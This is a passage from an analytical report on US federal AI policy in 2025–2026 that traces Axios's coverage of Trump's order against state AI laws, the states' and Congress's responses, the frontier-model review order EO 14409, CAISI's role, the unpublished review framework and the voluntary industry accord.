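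The next Axios story, *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, reported the reactions. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the AI safety law SB 53, promised a court fight if the administration tried to enforce the order. Alex Bores, who sponsored a similar bill in New York, said Trump was inviting "out-of-control AI development". DeSantis was going ahead with an AI Bill of Rights for Florida, and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had wanted an alternative to protect both children and competitiveness. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had fought the moratorium, offered to help Trump write the federal framework.

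### Whether "override" was misleading

In *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), published on 12 December, Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accused The New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and The Guardian of telling readers that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. He wrote that only Congress could do that, and credited NPR for reporting that the order was probably illegal. He mostly agrees, though, that a single federal standard would be better than the states' policies.

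He did not mention Axios, and its story was better than the headlines he criticized. "Targeting" in its headline is accurate. "To override" can describe the order's purpose, but a reader could easily take it to describe the effect. Axios never explains in the story that a president cannot override state laws alone.

Axios reported that the order works through lawsuits and grant conditions, that it asks Congress for a law, and that Congress had just refused to pass one. A careful reader could work out from this that state laws were still in force, but someone skimming the first few lines, as many newsletter readers do, probably would not. The story's most important omission was the November sentence about "Congress' job," which reappeared almost word for word a day later in the story about the states.

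A week later, Gold and Curi led their newsletter with the reasons the order "could crumble in court". Jed Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, told Axios that it was "difficult" to find discrimination against other states in laws driven by concerns about public safety, consumer protection and bias. Other experts questioned whether the executive branch could attach an unrelated AI condition to broadband money when the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend.

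The same issue contains the only follow-up from that month that certainly involved Curi. A spokesperson for Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told her Schatz was working with Representative Don Beyer on a way to block the order. Senator Ed Markey had already introduced a bill to deny it federal funds. Axios expected neither effort to win Republican support.

### What the agencies did in 2026

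The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January, one day before the deadline. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, found that the department was the only agency to finish its work on time. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the FTC statement, the Commerce list and the broadband conditions were all more than a month late. The version in Gold and Curi's newsletter names no reporter. Axios concluded that knocking down state laws "remains a distant goal", but noted that the agencies had a tight schedule for producing novel policies that could survive in court.

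Later the same day, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, to block Colorado's AI law, which requires disclosures about algorithms used for decisions such as mortgages and hiring. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the first time the government had intervened in a case against a state AI law. The Justice Department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity.

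The lawsuit therefore continued the previous July's campaign against "woke" AI and had little to do with a patchwork of rules or a race with China. The law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the government's complaint did not discuss effects on other states and that its press statement did not mention the task force. The case also contradicted the forecast in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the administration would first target the California and New York laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

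In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that it did so through a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government give its view without joining the case. The White House had promised not to target state laws that protect consumers and children, and it is hard to see how this filing fits that promise. (The department formed another AI task force in November, but that one coordinates enforcement against the misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.)

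The Commerce Department had still not published its list in late June, so the FCC's 90 days had not begun. The broadband money was also on hold. In March the agency in charge, NTIA, postponed its guidance to review public comments, according to Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. In June its head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that some of the remaining $21 billion would go to homes and businesses that still lacked service. By the end of that month, six senators from both parties and New England's independents were pressing for the rest of the guidance, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

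The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July, nearly four months late. Under the statement, the FTC would pursue companies that secretly steer their systems' answers toward goals other than the user's, including ideological ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The statement's main example was already out of date, because Colorado had repealed the rules at issue, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In its comments, EPIC (2026) argued that obeying a state consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt such laws.

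### What the states did

States kept legislating after the order. In June the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), that lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before, many of them about chatbots and children. The Illinois legislature had almost unanimously passed a bill that would require developers of large models to plan against catastrophes such as biological attacks. The bill went further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit of whether developers follow their plans. The Associated Press also wrote that the White House had not indicated it would go to court against a state AI law. That overlooks the Colorado case, unless the Associated Press meant only lawsuits that the government starts.

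Informal pressure worked better than the order's official tools, mostly on Republicans. In Utah, a White House memo sent mid-session killed an AI bill, an advocate told Gold for Gold and Curi's 6 March newsletter. Florida's House speaker refused to bring up DeSantis's bill, saying he shared the White House's view. That week 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by officials' attempts to make states drop such bills. In Tennessee, a Republican senator backed an amendment that removed the frontier-model rules from his own bill, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

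Even the unfinished broadband conditions had some effect. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reported that the threat to funding led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, so Gibson Dunn had underestimated that threat for at least one state. Axios described the White House's calls to state legislators as a "whack-a-mole approach" in place of an actual federal policy, which is probably the best short summary of how the order worked in its first months.

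### Bargaining in Congress

The White House sent Congress its recommendation in March 2026. Axios described it as a four-page starting point, more a list of priorities than a plan. It doubted that Republicans could fit all of it into one bipartisan bill.

Two proposals followed in June, both pairing preemption with new federal rules. The first was a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which Kelley (2026) covered on 4 June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Key members of both parties criticized it harshly.

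The second was the deal that Axios credited Gold and Curi with revealing. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) summarized their report that the White House was negotiating with senators over three years of preemption in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which covers AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn was leading work on the text, and free speech groups objected. This is the most important follow-up with Curi's name on it. It fits poorly with the idea that Washington had simply dropped safety, because the White House was now offering to support safety laws to get the preemption that industry wanted.

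There was no deal by the autumn. On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

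## The 2026 orders on reviewing advanced AI models

In the spring of 2026, while the White House was pressing Congress to override state AI laws, it began to consider reviewing the most advanced models itself. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April and gave only to a small group of trusted partners because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks.

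In May 2026 Axios reported renewed attention to AI safety, a year after writing that the days of putting safety first were "long gone". On 5 May its *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a "sea change" in Silicon Valley and Washington. It credited Curi and Gold with breaking the news the week before that officials were writing guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models, although the Pentagon had recently declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 8 May Gold and Curi led their newsletter with "Behind Washington's AI safety pivot".

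### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May at a photo event with technology executives. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand. The next morning Gold and Curi reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks had all spoken with Trump since Wednesday night. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

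The newsletter concluded that "for now, the accelerationists have won out", meaning people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. But Trump signed a similar order eleven days later.

In the meantime, Axios had published the draft as it stood when Trump "pulled the plug". The draft differs most clearly from the later order in how long the government would have to review a model. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that this period fell from 90 days to 30. Axios wrote that the draft had "stricter requirements", but companies' participation was voluntary under both versions, so the phrase probably refers mainly to the longer review.

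### What Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), without a ceremony. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, must first develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and set a threshold. The NSA director decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners that will get the model early so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

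Under the text, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", though Axios and O'Brien both described them as coming before its public release. Release to partners normally comes first. Anthropic's partners, for example, had Mythos while the public did not. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before ordinary users do.

Most of the order concerns cyber defense more generally. By 2 July, agencies had to prioritize protecting their own systems, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials would find software flaws and coordinate the fixes. CISA had to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The tests and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August. Under the order, the Attorney General must also prioritize prosecuting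 people who use AI to break into computers.

Nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or government clearance for releasing one. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, had pushed for that language. Sacks had also secured the shorter review and kept it voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. Axios wrote that the order let the White House "kick the can down the road" on rules for the most advanced models. That is fair about binding rules, but officials had sixty days to build a review process that had not existed in that form.

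The White House played down the process, posting that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year."

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but objected to the NSA director's discretion, which he thought officials could "weaponize" against companies such as Anthropic. The risk is small on paper because a covered model's developer has no duty to do anything, but the government had other ways to pressure a company. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported on 18 June that Anthropic was negotiating with officials to lift export controls on its latest models. It argued that the administration was shaping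 the industry through "case-by-case interventions without clear rules", which makes a voluntary request harder to refuse.

### CAISI's missing role

On 12 June, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* said AI safety "isn't the centerpiece" of the new policy. It argued that the agencies involved, the fast timetable and the lack of requirements for developers pointed to a policy about cybersecurity and national security. Part of its evidence was that the order gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

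CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing office, called the AI Safety Institute under Biden. In 2024 it agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. After the cuts of early 2025, Axios expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would also test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, before and after their release. It had renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the AI Action Plan. The headline of Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented these agreements as evidence of the pivot. The story also reported that Chris Fall had become CAISI's director because a former Anthropic employee had reportedly lost the job after four days.

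The announcement soon disappeared. A source told Axios that CAISI had been told to take it down while the White House worked out its order. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne who had worked in the Obama administration, said people would ask whether the center's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". The Commerce Department declined to answer Axios' questions, and a White House spokesperson said only that many agencies were contributing.

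The order's text supports Axios's reporting, though it does direct the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, the agency that contains CAISI. CAISI could have been involved indirectly that way, but it had no formal role in choosing which models the government would review.

### A drastic shift, or not about safety

In Scientific American, Cameron (2026) read the same order very differently, calling it a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The provisions on frontier models support this reading. The administration had promised to get out of the industry's way, but it was now asking to see new models before their release and would keep a classified standard for deciding which ones mattered. The law firm Arnold & Porter made the claim more carefully in *New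 Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), calling the order this administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI.

Cameron still overstates how new it was. CAISI's agreements already gave the government access to unreleased models, and the AI Action Plan had called for CAISI to assess advanced systems for national security risks. Cameron also writes that Biden's push for safety was voluntary, but Biden's order made sharing test results mandatory until Trump revoked it. Trump's order was weaker than that requirement.

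Axios described the order's scope more accurately. The threshold depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could evade human control, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Biden's definition of a covered model had included all of these dangers. The order's opening section presents security as part of maintaining America's "global AI dominance" and repeats the administration's opposition to "overly burdensome regulation".

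Axios had not been consistent, though. On 5 June, a week before the "centerpiece" article, Gold and Curi had described the order as one "on AI safety and cybersecurity". That issue's lead item, based on Curi's interview with Energy Department undersecretary Darío Gil, offers a more useful explanation, a "familiar pattern" in which a lab releases a frighteningly powerful model, officials scramble, states advance laws, and Congress then looks for a federal standard. Mythos and the June order fit the first half of that pattern well. Gil wanted the government to be "much more proactive", mainly so that America would stay ahead in science.

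### The framework that stayed private

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it wouldn't disclose the contents, though only the tests and the threshold were classified. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

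Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who described some details of the framework. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. That is an odd gap in a policy about cyberattacks, because a developer cannot take back an open model after release.

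Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that Trump's team was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). In 2023 he had accused Biden of building a back-door regulatory regime. The 2026 order rules out a mandatory license, so "licensing" overstates it. But Thierer was right about arbitrariness, since companies outside the briefings could not see the rules. Civil society groups wrote a letter asking for the framework's release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

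### The September order, the accord and the task force

On 2 September, Curi (2026) reported on disagreements inside the administration in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, writing that officials wanted the world to follow their lead on AI even as they dealt with "divisions at home". On 14 September, her colleague Zachary Basu (2026) described Trump as "all gas, no brakes" in *Washington's AI paralysis* and considered agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year.

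*AI+ Government* published its last issue on 25 September. Gold and Curi led with a letter that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had shared with Curi. It called for a binding AI treaty with China and international inspections. The "Why it matters" passage contrasted this with a president who "signals little inclination to pursue AI safeguards". Curi also broke the news that Trump would meet technology executives on 29 September. Gold was writing for Semafor by the end of the month.

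The meeting took place as she had reported, and on the same day Trump signed an agreement with the companies and an executive order that did not regulate anything. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that agencies would use the new term in official documents and communications.

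The agreement was a voluntary accord signed by Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Curi shared the byline on Axios' story about it, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), which highlighted Trump's remark that the companies were "going to be policing each other". But under the accord's terms, each company polices itself, promising internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the audit reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

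The idea may have come from one of the companies. In the Semafor article *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

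Axios reported on 2 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would be the new AI czar. Trump then announced the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", in a social media post. Clark (2026) covered the announcement on 4 October in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*. The force would coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.

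### Curi's story of 6 October

Curi again had the sole byline on *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), her story about the task force and her fullest on how the administration makes AI policy. She wrote that the group would bring scattered work "under one roof", but that any new rules would probably come out of a fight between rival camps. Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Curi expected Clayton to bring cohesion, as he does with the intelligence agencies.

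Curi interviewed the task force's co-chair, Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal government's personnel office. Kupor denied that the administration was failing to pay attention. He argued that the worst approach would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules with unintended consequences. This is a good argument against putting detailed technical rules in a statute, but not against regulation in general, because Congress can let an agency update the details. Even Biden's order let the Commerce Department change its compute threshold.

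Kupor also said there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" and that "we need to win". Curi's reporting on the camps makes the first claim hard to believe, at least about methods. The group has 120 days to prepare its recommendations, so they would be due around the beginning of February 2027. Kupor thought the group might propose dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, and he planned to start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

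For the time being, the administration was relying on the companies. Kupor and other officials told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law, which they considered comparable to those of traditional oversight. A company that misleads investors about an audit can indeed face lawsuits and penalties. But securities law protects investors, so a company that honestly disclosed a dangerous model and then released it would have much less to fear. Curi did not challenge the argument where she reported it, but under "The bottom line" she doubted that streamlining existing work without new laws would satisfy a public increasingly anxious about AI safety.

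Curi's most informative detail came from sources who told her that the voluntary reviews, "managed within the Commerce Department", had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. She does not name CAISI, but it is the department's testing body and had agreements with all three companies, so it very probably did the work. If so, the answer to Cohen's question in June is closer to "redefined" than "reduced", because CAISI would be doing the tests while the NSA director decided which models counted. The reviews also make the June order look more substantial than its voluntary wording suggested, although outsiders could not judge how thorough they were without the framework or the results.

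The balance between the camps has since changed. Baasch, who had worked with Sacks against mandatory licensing, was due to leave the White House at the end of September. Wiles has left the job of chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months.
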